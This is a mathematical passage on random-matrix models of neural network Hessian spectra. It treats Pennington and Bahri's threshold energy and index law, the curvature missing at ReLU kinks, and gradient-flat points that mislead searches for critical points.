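The gradient of the loss is Je/m, where e is the list of all mn errors. Each component of the gradient is a sum of mn products of an error and a derivative, divided by m. If the errors are independent of J and have mean zero, the positive and negative products largely cancel. Each component then has mean zero and variance 2εh/m, where h is the corresponding diagonal entry of H0, so it shrinks as m grows. In this sense, random errors allow the gradient to vanish in the limit, as Tanner also notes.

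The argument works for each component separately, but the number of components grows as well. If the mean eigenvalue of H0 is 1, the squared length of the whole gradient is about

(2ε/m) · 2n² = 2φL,

which does not shrink relative to the loss. A parameter setting with independent random errors is therefore not very close to a critical point in this sense.

At an exact critical point, Je = 0, which gives 2n² linear equations for the mn errors. When φ is below 1, there are fewer equations than errors, so nonzero solutions exist, but the errors are then no longer independent of J. When φ is 1 or more and J has independent normal entries, the only solution is e = 0. Taken literally, the model therefore has no critical points with positive energy in that range, although its formulas still produce a spectrum. Real networks can have such points because J may be degenerate. For example, in the two-weight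 network of the first section, J is zero at the origin, so the origin is a critical point whatever the error.

Bray and Dean did not have this difficulty. In a Gaussian random function of their type, the gradient at a point is independent of the Hessian and of the function's value there, so requiring a zero gradient does not change the distribution of the Hessian. A sum of squared errors is not Gaussian, so the requirement can change that distribution. Kent-Dobias (2024), in *Conditioning the complexity of random landscapes on marginal optima*, studied sums of squares of Gaussian random functions on a sphere. The Hessian of such a sum has the same two parts as a network's, plus a multiple of the identity that comes from the sphere. Kent-Dobias imposed the zero-gradient condition explicitly through the Kac–Rice formula, which made the calculation much longer, and considered maximising the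 sum because that is easier to analyse than minimising it.

In at least one case, the simple form still holds under the condition. Anschuetz (2021), in *Critical Points in Quantum Generative Models*, derived a random function that approximates the loss of certain models that run on quantum computers. At a critical point with loss x, this function's Hessian is, up to constant factors, a Wishart matrix plus √x times an independent Wigner matrix, minus x times the identity. The first two terms have the same form as Pennington and Bahri's model, but Anschuetz derived their independence rather than assuming it. The third term, which has no counterpart in Pennington and Bahri's model, shifts the whole spectrum left as the loss rises.

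Anschuetz's function also has a capacity ratio, the number of parameters divided by the number of independent samples in the Wishart matrix. Almost all local minima lie far above the global minimum when this ratio is below 1, and close to it when the ratio is 1 or more. The function shows that a Wishart-plus-Wigner Hessian can arise at true critical points, but it describes a quantum model, so it cannot confirm the assumptions for neural networks.

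*The Wasteland of Random Supergravities* acknowledges the same gap in its own model. It models part of its Hessian as a Wigner matrix, which is an approximation because the actual matrix at a critical point has to satisfy the critical-point condition.

### The cubic equation

With these assumptions, the calculation follows the recipe for adding freely independent matrices. Pennington and Bahri give H0 a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum with σ = 1, which amounts to choosing its mean eigenvalue as the unit of curvature. They give H1 a semicircular spectrum with σ = √(2ε), the standard deviation of the errors. In a network, the size of H1 also depends on the number of examples, and the refined model includes this dependence. The two R-transforms are

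R(H0) = 1/(1 − φg) and R(H1) = 2εg.

Their sum goes into the equation R(G) + 1/G = z for the Stieltjes transform G of the Hessian:

1/(1 − φG) + 2εG + 1/G = z.

Multiplying by G(1 − φG) and collecting powers of G gives the cubic

2εφG³ − (2ε + φz)G² + (z + φ − 1)G − 1 = 0.

Two limits check the cubic equation. When ε = 0, the cubic term disappears, and the remaining quadratic is the equation for the Marchenko–Pastur law. When φ = 0, the cubic becomes 2εG² − (z − 1)G + 1 = 0, the equation for a semicircle law centred at 1. In this limit every eigenvalue of H0 equals 1, so H0 only shifts the spectrum of H1.

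To find the density at a real number λ, one sets z = λ and solves for G. If all three solutions are real, the density at λ is zero. If two are complex, the density is the absolute value of their imaginary part divided by π. A computer program that works with complex z has to choose one of the three solutions at every point, and near the edges of the spectrum they come close together. In *Free Decompression with Algebraic Spectral Curves*, Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) solve this problem for polynomial equations of any degree by starting where the correct solution is easy to identify and following it continuously from there. They use the "Pennington–Bahri law" to test a method that infers the spectrum of a very large matrix from a small part of the matrix.

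### How the spectrum changes with energy

The R-transforms already describe the main effect. Expanding their sum in powers of g gives

R(g) = 1 + (φ + 2ε)g + φ²g² + ….

The mean eigenvalue is therefore 1 at every energy, while the variance, φ + 2ε, grows with the energy ε. In a Gaussian landscape, by contrast, raising the energy shifts the spectrum without changing its width.

The third coefficient, φ², measures the asymmetry of the spectrum. It does not depend on ε, so it matters less as the variance grows. At low energy the spectrum resembles the Marchenko–Pastur law, with eigenvalues crowded near the lower edge and a long tail to the right. At high energy it approaches a broad semicircle, almost half of which lies below zero.

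Adams, Pennington and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Spectral Density of Large Implicit Matrices*, published an exact formula for the index, which they introduced as not particularly illuminating. It consists of an algebraic term and two arctangents. For φ = 1/2, their formula and the cubic give these values:

| Energy ε | Lower edge | Upper edge | Index α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 2.91 | 0 |
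| 0.0113 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.20 | 3.00 | 0.064 |
| 0.25 | −0.81 | 3.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | −2.08 | 4.29 | 0.30 |

As the energy ε rises from 0 to 0.05, the lower edge of the spectrum falls by 0.28, while the upper edge rises by only 0.08. The lower edge moves further because more eigenvalues are crowded near it. Adding a small, freely independent Wigner matrix effectively makes the eigenvalues push one another apart, and the push on an edge is stronger when many eigenvalues lie close to it.

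The index rises quickly with ε at first and then slowly. At ε = 1/2, the energy of a network that always outputs zero, the index is still only about a quarter. It approaches one half only when the errors are so large that H0 hardly matters.

### The threshold energy

Below a certain energy ε_c the whole spectrum is positive. To find this energy, one needs the position of the lower edge. Let z lie to the left of all eigenvalues, where G is real and negative, and write s = −G. By the definition of G, s is the average of 1/(λ − z) over the spectrum. The equation for G becomes

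z = 1/(1 + φs) − 2εs − 1/s.

As z moves to the right from minus infinity, s grows from zero, until z reaches the largest value that the right-hand side can take. For any larger z there is no solution with real positive s, which means that z has entered the spectrum. The lower edge E is therefore the maximum of the right-hand side over positive s, and setting its derivative to zero gives

1/s² = 2ε + φ/(1 + φs)².

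At the threshold E is zero. Combining this condition with the previous two equations eliminates ε and leaves a quadratic for s,

2φ(1 − φ)s² + (1 − 4φ)s − 2 = 0,

whose positive solution is s = (4φ − 1 + √(1 + 8φ)) / (4φ(1 − φ)). Putting this back into the equation for 1/s² gives the threshold:

ε_c = (1 − 20φ − 8φ² + (1 + 8φ)^(3/2)) / 16.

| φ | Lower edge of H0 | Threshold ε_c | Share of the energy 1/2 |
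|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 25% |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.0435 | 8.7% |
| 1/2 | 0.086 | 0.0113 | 2.3% |
| 3/4 | 0.018 | 0.0013 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row follows from the limit as φ goes to zero, where the spectrum becomes a semicircle centred at 1 with half-width 2√(2ε). Its lower edge reaches zero when 2√(2ε) = 1, which gives ε = 1/8.

Near φ = 1 the threshold is approximately (2/27)(1 − φ)³. The lower edge of H0's spectrum is at (1 − √φ)², or about (1 − φ)²/4, so its distance to zero shrinks as the square of 1 − φ. The edge's speed with respect to ε is 2s, twice the average reciprocal distance from the edge to the eigenvalues, and this grows in proportion to 1/(1 − φ). Dividing the distance by the speed gives the third power.

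In the model, all typical critical points above ε_c are therefore saddles, and a network with nearly as many parameters as effective examples has minima only at very low loss. This is consistent with the view of Dauphin and colleagues that bad local minima are rare, and adds a dependence on the amount of data. Ge and colleagues go further and use ε_c to test whether a given critical point is a minimum. The limiting spectrum is not precise enough for this test, because a critical point with three negative eigenvalues among 20,000 has an index of almost zero but is still a saddle.

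When φ exceeds 1, there is no positive threshold. Adding even the smallest Wigner matrix spreads the zero eigenvalues of H0, which are a fraction 1 − 1/φ of the total, into a narrow semicircle around zero, making half of them negative. For φ = 2, the index jumps from zero to about 1/4 as soon as ε is positive. The jump probably matters little for actual critical points, because the Wishart model of J allows none with positive energy when φ > 1.

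The values in the table depend on the scale that Pennington and Bahri chose for H1. If the variance of its eigenvalues were ε instead of 2ε, every threshold would double, but the exponent of the law that follows would stay the same.

### The origin of the 3/2 power

Just above the threshold, Pennington and Bahri found that the index grows as

α ∝ (ε − ε_c)^(3/2).

This law combines two facts about the lower edge E. First, the density rises from the edge as c√(λ − E), where c is a constant. This follows because E is a smooth maximum, near which the change in z is proportional to minus the square of the change in s. For z slightly above E, the change in s must therefore be imaginary, with a size proportional to √(z − E), and dividing this imaginary part by π gives the density. Second, E passes through zero at a finite speed v = 2s, so E ≈ −v(ε − ε_c) near the threshold.

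The index is the area under the density between E and zero:

α ≈ ∫ c√(λ − E) dλ = (2/3)c|E|^(3/2) ≈ (2/3)c·v^(3/2)·(ε − ε_c)^(3/2).

For φ = 1/2, the speed is about 6.5 and c is about 2.55, so α ≈ 28(ε − ε_c)^(3/2). This approximation is good only near the threshold. At ε = 0.015, one third above the threshold, the power law gives an index of 0.0064 and the exact formula gives 0.0052. At ε = 0.05, the power law gives 0.21, more than three times the exact value of 0.064. An experiment to measure the exponent therefore has to work with very small indices, such as 0.0052, which corresponds to about five negative eigenvalues in a network with 1,000 parameters.

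Both facts also hold outside this model. Bao, Erdős and Schnelli proved in *On the support of the free additive convolution* (2018) that a sum of two freely independent matrices has square-root edges whenever each spectrum occupies a single interval and its density near each end behaves like a power of the distance to that end, with an exponent between −1 and 1. The semicircle and Marchenko–Pastur laws meet this condition for φ below 1, and so do many others. Other kinds of edge can occur when an exponent exceeds 1.

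The constant speed is even less specific, because any smoothly moving edge passes zero at a nearly constant speed unless it stops there. Bray and Dean's shifting semicircle has the same exponent for this reason. The refined ReLU model also has an exponent of 3/2, although its H1 is quite different.

A measured exponent of 3/2 is therefore weak evidence for Pennington and Bahri's model. It would support a square-root edge that crosses zero smoothly, but a shifted semicircle and many other sums of random matrices would give the same exponent as a Wishart-plus-Wigner matrix. The model's predictions that ε_c declines as φ increases and that the spectrum changes shape are more specific.

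An exponent other than 3/2 would be more informative. Bray and Dean report that in most simulations of glass-forming liquids, the index rose linearly with the energy for indices up to about 0.1. They suggest that the energy of such a liquid may not be a Gaussian random function, or that the simulations may have found an unrepresentative sample of critical points because the runs started from thermal equilibrium. A linear law down to the threshold would also be hard to reconcile with Pennington and Bahri's model. According to *Landscape complexity beyond invariance and the elastic manifold* (2021), adding a freely independent semicircular matrix to any other matrix gives an eigenvalue density that falls to zero at its outer edges at least as fast as a square root. If such an edge crosses zero at a finite rate as the energy changes, the exponent can be larger than 3/2 but not smaller.

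## The refined model for a ReLU network

Pennington and Bahri refined their model by working out H1 for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and replacing the Wigner matrix with a random matrix that keeps some of H1's structure.

### The blocks of H1

The network again has n inputs, n hidden units and n outputs. For each hidden unit, let w be the vector of weights leading into it and v the vector of weights leading out of it. The output is

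ŷ = Σ v·ReLU(w·x),

summed over the hidden units. A unit is active on an example if w·x is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output is linear in the first layer's weights and also linear in the second layer's. Two weights from the same layer therefore have a second derivative of zero, and H1 has nonzero entries only in the off-diagonal blocks, which link the two layers. Within each layer the Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton term, as *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) also notes.

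Even the off-diagonal blocks are mostly empty, because an incoming and an outgoing weight interact only if they belong to the same hidden unit. For n = 100, this leaves 2 million nonzero entries out of 400 million. For each hidden unit they form an n × n matrix

B = (1/m) Σ exᵀ, summed over the examples on which the unit is active,

and its transpose. Here e is the vector of the n errors on an example. Each single error enters one row of B for every unit that is active on its example, so with n = 100 it affects about 5,000 entries of these matrices. This is why the entries of H1 can't be independent.

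The part of H1 that belongs to one hidden unit has the rows (0, B) and (Bᵀ, 0). If (p, q) is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue λ, then (p, −q) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −λ. The eigenvalues therefore come in pairs ±λ, where the λ's are the singular values of B, the square roots of the eigenvalues of BBᵀ. The two-weight network of the first section is the smallest case, with eigenvalues +1 and −1. This symmetry is exact for H1 at any network width, whereas the spectrum of a Wigner matrix is symmetric only in the limit of large size.

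### A product of two Gaussian matrices

With random weights, each unit is active on about half of the examples, so B is 1/m times the product of an n × m/2 matrix of errors and an m/2 × n matrix of inputs. Under Pennington and Bahri's assumptions, both matrices have independent normal entries, with variance 2ε for the errors and 1 for the inputs. H1 becomes n copies of the same random block, one for each hidden unit.

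Each entry of B is a sum of m/2 products, so its variance is ε/m. The average squared singular value is n times this, or εφ/2, since φ = 2n/m. This is also the variance of the eigenvalues of H1. It shrinks as the number of examples grows, because independent errors cancel when they are averaged. In the first model, the variance was 2ε for any number of examples.

Pennington and Bahri took the full spectrum from earlier work on products of random matrices. Dupic and Pérez Castillo (2014), in *Spectral density of products of Wishart dilute random matrices. Part I*, found that the spectrum for a product of M matrices solves a polynomial equation of degree M + 1, which is a cubic here. *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices* (2010) treats the same kind of product with free probability. The resulting R-transform of H1 is

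R(g) = εφg / (2 − εφ²g²) = (εφ/2)g + (ε²φ³/4)g³ + ….

The first term alone would give a semicircle. The later terms raise the peak and lengthen the tails. For φ = 1/2, the density at zero is 1.41 times that of a semicircle with the same variance, and the edges lie 2.35 standard deviations from zero instead of 2. As φ goes to zero, the shape approaches the semicircle. When φ exceeds 1, each unit has fewer active examples than inputs, and a fraction 1 − 1/φ of the eigenvalues of H1 is exactly zero.

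### What the copies leave out

Each hidden unit has its own mask, the set of examples on which it is active, so the blocks are not exact copies of one another. Two units with random weights share about half of their active examples, so corresponding entries of their blocks have a correlation of about one half. This correlation alone does not affect the limiting spectrum of H1, because each block follows the same law however it relates to the others. However, identical blocks would repeat every eigenvalue n times, and separate masks prevent this. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) derives H1 for linear networks, where the blocks of a network with one hidden layer are identical.

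The masks also depend on the data, since a unit is active only on inputs with w·x > 0. For a single block, this dependence does not matter if the errors are independent of the inputs. Flipping the signs of both e and x leaves their product unchanged, and doing so at random turns the selected half of the normal distribution back into a full one. Apart from small fluctuations in the number of active examples, the block has exactly the distribution of a product of two Gaussian matrices.

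*Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) handled the same kind of dependence rigorously. It proved results about the sizes of Hessian blocks at random initialisation, partly by showing that the dependence between ReLU masks and data fades as the number of inputs grows. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) calls this "asymptotic independence". Neither result covers trained weights.

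The assumption about the errors is much less reliable. Suppose a network should reproduce its inputs but outputs zero, so that e = −x and ε = 1/2. As the number of examples grows, B approaches −½ times the identity, and the eigenvalues of H1 stay at ±1/2. The refined model instead predicts that their standard deviation is √φ/2, which is only 0.05 at φ = 0.01.

This example is not a critical point, but a zero gradient would not remove all such correlation. A zero gradient requires Bw = 0 and Bᵀv = 0 for each hidden unit, which restricts each block only along that unit's own two weight vectors. If all the blocks were the same matrix B and the units' weight vectors were linearly independent, these conditions would force B to be zero. The copies can therefore model the spectrum of H1 at a critical point, but not H1 itself.

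*Rethinking Activation Functions* bounds the eigenvalues of H1 without assuming that the errors e and inputs x are independent. No eigenvalue exceeds, in absolute value, the product of the lengths of e and x, averaged over examples. For n = 100, ε = 1/4 and inputs of variance 1, this bound is about 71, while the refined model predicts a largest eigenvalue of 0.59 at φ = 1/2. Only a very particular alignment of errors and inputs could come near the bound, but the gap shows how much the model's prediction depends on their independence.

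### Why H0 remained a Wishart matrix

Pennington and Bahri did not refine H0 in the same way, because its structure is harder to handle. For the second layer, H0 contains n identical copies of the matrix of average products between hidden-unit outputs, one for each network output. For the first layer, the block linking two hidden units is v·v′ times the average of xxᵀ over the examples on which both are active. Both parts are Kronecker products or averages of them. A Kronecker product is built by multiplying each entry of one matrix by the whole of a second matrix. The entries also depend on the ReLU nonlinearity, and further blocks link the two layers.

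A Wishart matrix has none of this structure. Its spectrum could still be a good approximation, but the Marchenko–Pastur law lacks the outliers that ReLU produces. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is positive, which gives each of the n copies an eigenvalue that grows in proportion to n.

These large eigenvalues matter little for Pennington and Bahri's question. When the index is small, it depends on how far the lower end of H0's spectrum is from zero and how many eigenvalues are near that end. At φ = 1/2, for example, the eigenvalues of H1 are at most about 0.34 in absolute value when the Hessian's first negative eigenvalues appear. Adding H1 therefore shifts each eigenvalue of H0, in sorted order, by at most that amount. The Hessian has at most as many negative eigenvalues as H0 has eigenvalues below 0.34, so a model of H0 needs to be accurate only there.

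### The quartic equation and the new threshold

The mean eigenvalue σ of H0 is no longer a free choice of unit, because inputs of variance 1 now fix the scale of H1. Weights of variance 2/n in both layers, a common choice for ReLU networks, give σ = 1. With this value, adding the two R-transforms gives

1/(1 − φG) + εφG/(2 − εφ²G²) + 1/G = z,

which is equivalent to the quartic equation

εφ³zG⁴ + εφ²(2 − φ − z)G³ − (2φz + εφ(1 − φ))G² + 2(z + φ − 1)G − 2 = 0.

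At ε = 0 it reduces to the quadratic for the Marchenko–Pastur law.

The threshold again follows from the lower edge. With s = −G, the edge is the maximum of

z = 1/(1 + φs) − εφs/(2 − εφ²s²) − 1/s.

At the threshold, both z and its derivative are zero. It helps to write r = εφ²s²/(2 − εφ²s²), because the two conditions then reduce to a quadratic,

3r² + (1 + 2φ)r − φ(1 − φ) = 0,

and its positive solution gives the threshold. For general σ, Pennington and Bahri's formula is

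ε_c = σ²(27 − 18χ − χ² + 8χ^(3/2)) / (32φ(1 − φ)³), with χ = 1 + 16φ − 8φ².

For small φ, it approaches σ²/(2φ), and near φ = 1, it vanishes as (8/27)σ²(1 − φ)³. The table compares the two models for σ = 1.

| φ | ε_c, first model | ε_c, refined model | Variance of H1 at ε_c, first model | Variance of H1 at ε_c, refined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.125 | 1/(2φ) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.0435 | 0.627 | 0.0870 | 0.0784 |
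| 1/2 | 0.0113 | 0.0810 | 0.0225 | 0.0203 |
| 3/4 | 0.0013 | 0.0063 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| near 1 | (2/27)(1 − φ)³ | (8/27)(1 − φ)³ | (4/27)(1 − φ)³ | (4/27)(1 − φ)³ |

When data are plentiful, the refined thresholds are much higher than those in the first model. Below φ ≈ 0.28 they exceed 1/2, the energy of a network that always outputs zero. In the first model, minima could occur only at a small fraction of that energy for most values of φ. The claim that minima have low loss therefore holds in the refined model only when the network has enough parameters relative to its data.

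Near the threshold, though, the two models behave alike. The index grows as the 3/2 power of ε − ε_c, and ε_c vanishes as the cube of 1 − φ. Because the models' H1 matrices are so different, Pennington and Bahri inferred that H0 governs the behaviour near the threshold. The 3/2 exponent alone is weak evidence for this, since many other models share it.

The last two columns of the table give better support. When the thresholds are measured by the variance of H1 instead of the energy, the two models differ by at most 11%, because the higher terms of the R-transform multiply the effect of the first term by 1 + r, and r never exceeds 0.112 at the threshold. The detailed shape of H1's spectrum therefore has little effect on the threshold, and the spectrum's size accounts for nearly all of the fourteenfold difference in ε_c at φ = 1/4. Both models use the same Marchenko–Pastur law for H0, so their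 agreement doesn't test whether that law is right.

### Curvature at the kinks

The zero blocks of H1 depend on no unit switching on or off. The ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Its second derivative is undefined there and zero everywhere else. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) writes the second derivatives with a spike of unit area at each kink, then sets the spikes to zero, assuming that no example lies exactly on a kink. Automatic differentiation software also omits the spikes.

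Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that the spikes can't be ignored when the loss is an average over a continuous distribution of inputs. His example is the function ReLU(x − w), with one parameter w and a standard normal input x. For almost every x, its second derivative with respect to w is zero, so the average of these second derivatives is zero as well. But the average of the function itself has slope −P(x > w), and differentiating again gives

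e^(−w²/2)/√(2π),

the normal density at w. At w = 0 the true curvature is 0.40, while averaging the per-example Hessians gives 0 for any number of examples.

With a finite sample of m examples, the average of the function is piecewise linear, and its slope changes by 1/m at each data point. With 1,000 examples, the kinks near w = 0 are about 0.0025 apart. A step of 0.1 crosses about 40 of them and changes the slope by about 0.04, as a curvature of 0.40 would imply. This curvature appears only over distances longer than the gaps between kinks.

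*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) suggests that the omission can matter in practice. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the gradient, a method whose updates use the Hessian. The penalty improved test accuracy in networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and reduced it in ReLU networks. Without the penalty, the two kinds of network did equally well. Adding an artificial second derivative to the ReLU, or removing the GELU's, changed how well the penalty worked.

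For squared loss, the missing term for a hidden unit is the average of (e·v)xxᵀ over inputs on the unit's boundary w·x = 0, weighted by the density of inputs there. It belongs in the first layer's diagonal block of H1. The refined model sets that block to zero, so including the term would also break the exact pairing of eigenvalues.

Itin (2026) calculated this term in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* for "student" networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network from normally distributed inputs, with the student's incoming weight vectors scaled to unit length. For one student unit and one teacher unit with outgoing weights of the same sign, the term is negative unless their incoming weight vectors are parallel. If the vectors are perpendicular and both outgoing weights are 1, the term contributes a curvature of −0.32 towards the teacher's vector and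 −0.16 in the other directions perpendicular to the student's. With several units, the contributions can oppose one another, and in Itin's examples the eigenvalues of the missing term ranged from −0.95 to +0.07. An index computed from per-example Hessians can therefore miss negative curvature in the expected loss.

Itin also notes that the ordinary Hessian has no such term at a typical point when the dataset is finite. Pennington and Bahri's zero blocks are therefore correct for the matrix that software computes, but that matrix may not predict how the loss changes over a step that switches many units on or off. If the errors are independent with mean zero, as Pennington and Bahri assume, the missing term would also average to zero. It matters when the errors near a unit's boundary have a consistent sign, as they did in Itin's networks.

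## Tests on small networks

Pennington and Bahri tested their model on networks small enough to compute every eigenvalue. They checked three parts of the model separately, then searched for critical points to measure how the index depends on the energy. Later work cast doubt on whether such searches find critical points.

### Checks on the parts of the Hessian

To test free independence, Pennington and Bahri trained a network with 20 hidden units on 150 CIFAR-10 images of reduced size. They compared the spectrum of H0 + H1 with that of H0 + QH1Qᵀ, where Q is a random rotation. The rotation keeps the eigenvalues of H1 but randomizes its eigenvectors, so by Voiculescu's theorem H0 and QH1Qᵀ are freely independent in the limit of large matrices. The two spectra differed only slightly.

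The test is well chosen because it needs neither the Wishart nor the Wigner assumption, but it loses power when H1 is small. If b is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H1, each sorted eigenvalue of either sum lies within b of the corresponding eigenvalue of H0. Corresponding eigenvalues of the two sums therefore differ by at most 2b, regardless of how the eigenvectors of H0 and H1 are aligned. Training shrinks the errors and therefore H1, so two histograms drawn on the scale of H0 may look alike even if free independence fails. Any failure would matter most near zero, where the orthogonality that Jacot and colleagues found would preserve negative eigenvalues that free independence removes. Testing a single trained network also provides little evidence about high-energy saddles, where H1 is larger.

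The test of H1 replaced the network's real errors with random noise before computing the spectrum. Each block of H1 is then close to a product of two random matrices, so the agreement with the refined model's formula is unsurprising. The test shows that the formula still works for a small network whose hidden units share inputs and have different masks. It can't test the doubtful assumption that a trained network's errors behave like noise.

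The third check was of the gap between zero and the smallest eigenvalues of H0, which is σ(1 − √φ)² under the Marchenko–Pastur law. Pennington and Bahri measured the gap in networks with 16 hidden units, using 30 runs for each point, and fitted one parameter to match the predicted curve. The gap is worth testing because it matters when the index is small. However, H0 must have zero eigenvalues once φ exceeds 1, whatever its distribution, so only the shape of the curve below φ = 1, not the closing of the gap, is evidence for the law. Because the scale was fitted, the check also did not test the size of the gap. The threshold energy depends on the number of eigenvalues just above the gap as well as on the gap itself.

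### The survey of critical points

Measuring the index requires critical points at many energies, and ordinary training rarely stops at a saddle. Pennington and Bahri therefore minimised a different function,

g(θ) = ½‖∇L(θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly at the critical points of L, whether they are minima or saddles. They started the searches from points along training runs, chosen so that their losses were evenly spread. In all they made about 50,000 runs on tanh networks of width 16 with random data, and kept those that ended with a squared gradient norm of 10⁻⁶ or less.

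The networks had to memorise random data, which has no structure that could conflict with the model's assumptions about the data. However, the refined model assumes ReLU units, and these networks used tanh units. A tanh unit has a nonzero second derivative, so the first layer's block of H1 is no longer zero. Pennington and Bahri told Frye and colleagues, whose own tests appear below, that the searches performed worse with ReLU units, which was a practical reason to avoid them. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump where a unit switches on, so it may not shrink smoothly to zero near a minimum.

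For small indices, the measured index followed the 3/2 power of ε − ε_c. At larger indices, the observations departed from the predicted curve.

Using small networks limits the precision of the measured exponent. A network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs has 512 parameters, so each negative eigenvalue changes the index by about 0.002. An index of 0.0052, the earlier example of a value small enough for the 3/2 law, corresponds to fewer than three negative eigenvalues in this network. Averaging over many critical points helps only if they are a representative sample.

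### The measured threshold

The survey also gave an unexpected result for the threshold. The energy of the minima was close to

½(1 − φ)²,

whereas both versions of the theory have a threshold that vanishes as the cube of 1 − φ.

| φ | First model | Refined model, σ = 1 | ½(1 − φ)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.125 | 1/(2φ) | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.0435 | 0.627 | 0.281 |
| 1/2 | 0.0113 | 0.0810 | 0.125 |
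| 3/4 | 0.0013 | 0.0063 | 0.031 |
| near 1 | (2/27)(1 − φ)³ | (8/27)(1 − φ)³ | ½(1 − φ)² |

The last two columns do not differ by a constant factor. The refined value is more than twice the measured one at φ = 1/4 and about a fifth of it at φ = 3/4. The different activation function could account for a constant factor, because the refined threshold is proportional to σ², which depends on the network. But to match the measurements, σ² would have to grow elevenfold between these two ratios, and near φ = 1 it would have to grow without limit, in proportion to 1/(1 − φ). Trained weights may well change in size with the amount of data, but the theory does not explain this kind of growth.

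The measured formula behaves as expected at both ends. When random examples greatly outnumber parameters, a network can hardly do better than output zero, which gives an energy of 1/2. When there are as many parameters as effective examples, it can in principle fit them all. Between these ends, a linear model with P parameters and M independent random targets of variance 1 has an energy of ½(1 − φ), because fitting removes P of the M independent components of the error. At φ = 1/2 this is 0.25, twice the measured value. A neural network can be expected to do better because it can adjust its hidden units as well as its output weights, but this does not explain why the improvement should be exactly another factor of 1 − φ.

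The comparison with ε_c may also make the theory look slightly worse than it is. In the model, typical critical points are minima at every energy from zero up to ε_c. On random data with φ below 1, a real network generally can't reach zero loss, so the energy of its minima also has a lower limit above zero. The measured formula may partly describe how much random data a network can memorise, which the model leaves out.

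Pennington and Bahri left the formula as an open problem, and nobody appears to have published a derivation of it since.

### Why a search can stop in the wrong place

The function g has a weakness as a tool for finding critical points. Its gradient is

∇g = H∇L,

which vanishes where ∇L is zero, but also where ∇L is nonzero and the Hessian multiplies it to zero. The vectors that a matrix multiplies to zero form its kernel. If the gradient lies in the Hessian's kernel, a small step along the gradient leaves the slope unchanged to first order, and the search has no local information about how to reduce it. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, call such places gradient-flat points. The name refers to the lack of curvature along the gradient; the loss itself may be steep there.

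They illustrate the problem with a polynomial in two variables:

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

In the y direction, f is a valley with its floor at y = 0. Along the floor, the slope is x³ − 6x + 9 and the curvature is 3x² − 6. The slope is zero only at x = −3, which is the function's only critical point and its minimum. The curvature is zero at x = √2, where the slope is 3.34.

Suppose a search for small gradients starts at x = 3, where the slope is 18. Moving left reduces the slope until x = √2 and then increases it. The search therefore stops at √2, although f has no critical point nearby. The squared slope has fallen from 324 to about 11, which could look like convergence to zero on an ordinary graph.

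Newton's method, which Dauphin and colleagues used, has the same difficulty, because dividing by a curvature close to zero makes its steps enormous near x = √2. Practical versions accept a step only if it reduces the gradient, so they settle at the same false target. In Frye and colleagues' trials, some runs oscillated around this point, while others happened to take a long step to the true minimum.

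Chemists had encountered this problem long before. Frye and colleagues trace the minimisation of g to a 1972 paper on molecular transition states, and other researchers criticised the method in 1981. Two groups studying simulated liquids reinvented it in 2000, and others made the same criticism in 2002. On some energy surfaces, there are more false solutions than true ones.

### A network with known critical points

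In *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder*, Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2019) tested such searches on a network without nonlinearities, whose critical points are known. The network had 16 inputs, 4 hidden units and 16 outputs, and its task was to reproduce its input. The data were 10,000 samples of 16 independent normal features, with variances from 1 to 16. At each critical point, the network reproduces some choice of up to four features and outputs zero for the rest. If critical points that differ only by weight changes that leave the output unchanged are counted as one, there are 2,517. One is a minimum, at which the network reproduces the four features with the largest variances, and the other 2,516 are saddles.

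One can work out the true relation between loss and index by hand. At a critical point with four reproduced features, the mean squared error per output is the sum of the omitted variances divided by 16. There is one downhill direction for every pair of a reproduced feature and an omitted one with larger variance, since the network would gain by exchanging them. Counting these pairs gives a straight line,

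loss = 4.875 + 8α,

and the critical points with fewer features lie on or close to it.

Frye and colleagues ran each of three methods 150 times. Minimising the squared gradient norm, the method of Pennington and Bahri, got stuck above a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ in 62.7% of runs. Its successful runs took roughly a hundred times as many steps as those of the two Newton methods. Newton-MR, which works better with nearly singular Hessians, gave the best results.

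The results depended heavily on the cut-off. When they stopped each Newton-MR run as soon as its squared gradient norm fell below 10⁻⁶, the points had inaccurate losses and indices, especially at low loss, where the 3/2 law should hold. With a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰, the match was good. They also took points straight from the training runs, without searching for critical points. These points fell on an upward-bending curve like the ones in earlier work, although the true relation is a straight line.

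Even the accurate critical points were a biased sample, because the searches favoured those that reproduce high-variance features, plus a few others that varied from one training run to the next. Frye and colleagues measured the variety of reproduced features by its entropy, which would be 4 bits if all 16 were equally common. Starting points spread evenly over the loss, as in Pennington and Bahri's survey, gave 3.05 bits. Points spread evenly over the training steps, as Dauphin and colleagues chose them, gave only 2.22 bits. Adding moderate noise to the starting points reduced the bias in both cases but did not remove it.

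The cut-off needed for one network can't be applied directly to another. Multiplying a loss by 10 multiplies its squared gradient norm by 100 without moving any critical point, and the error in the index depends on how quickly the Hessian changes nearby. The linear test shows that a cut-off of 10⁻⁶ can be too loose, but it may be strict enough for other networks.

### Results with Swish units

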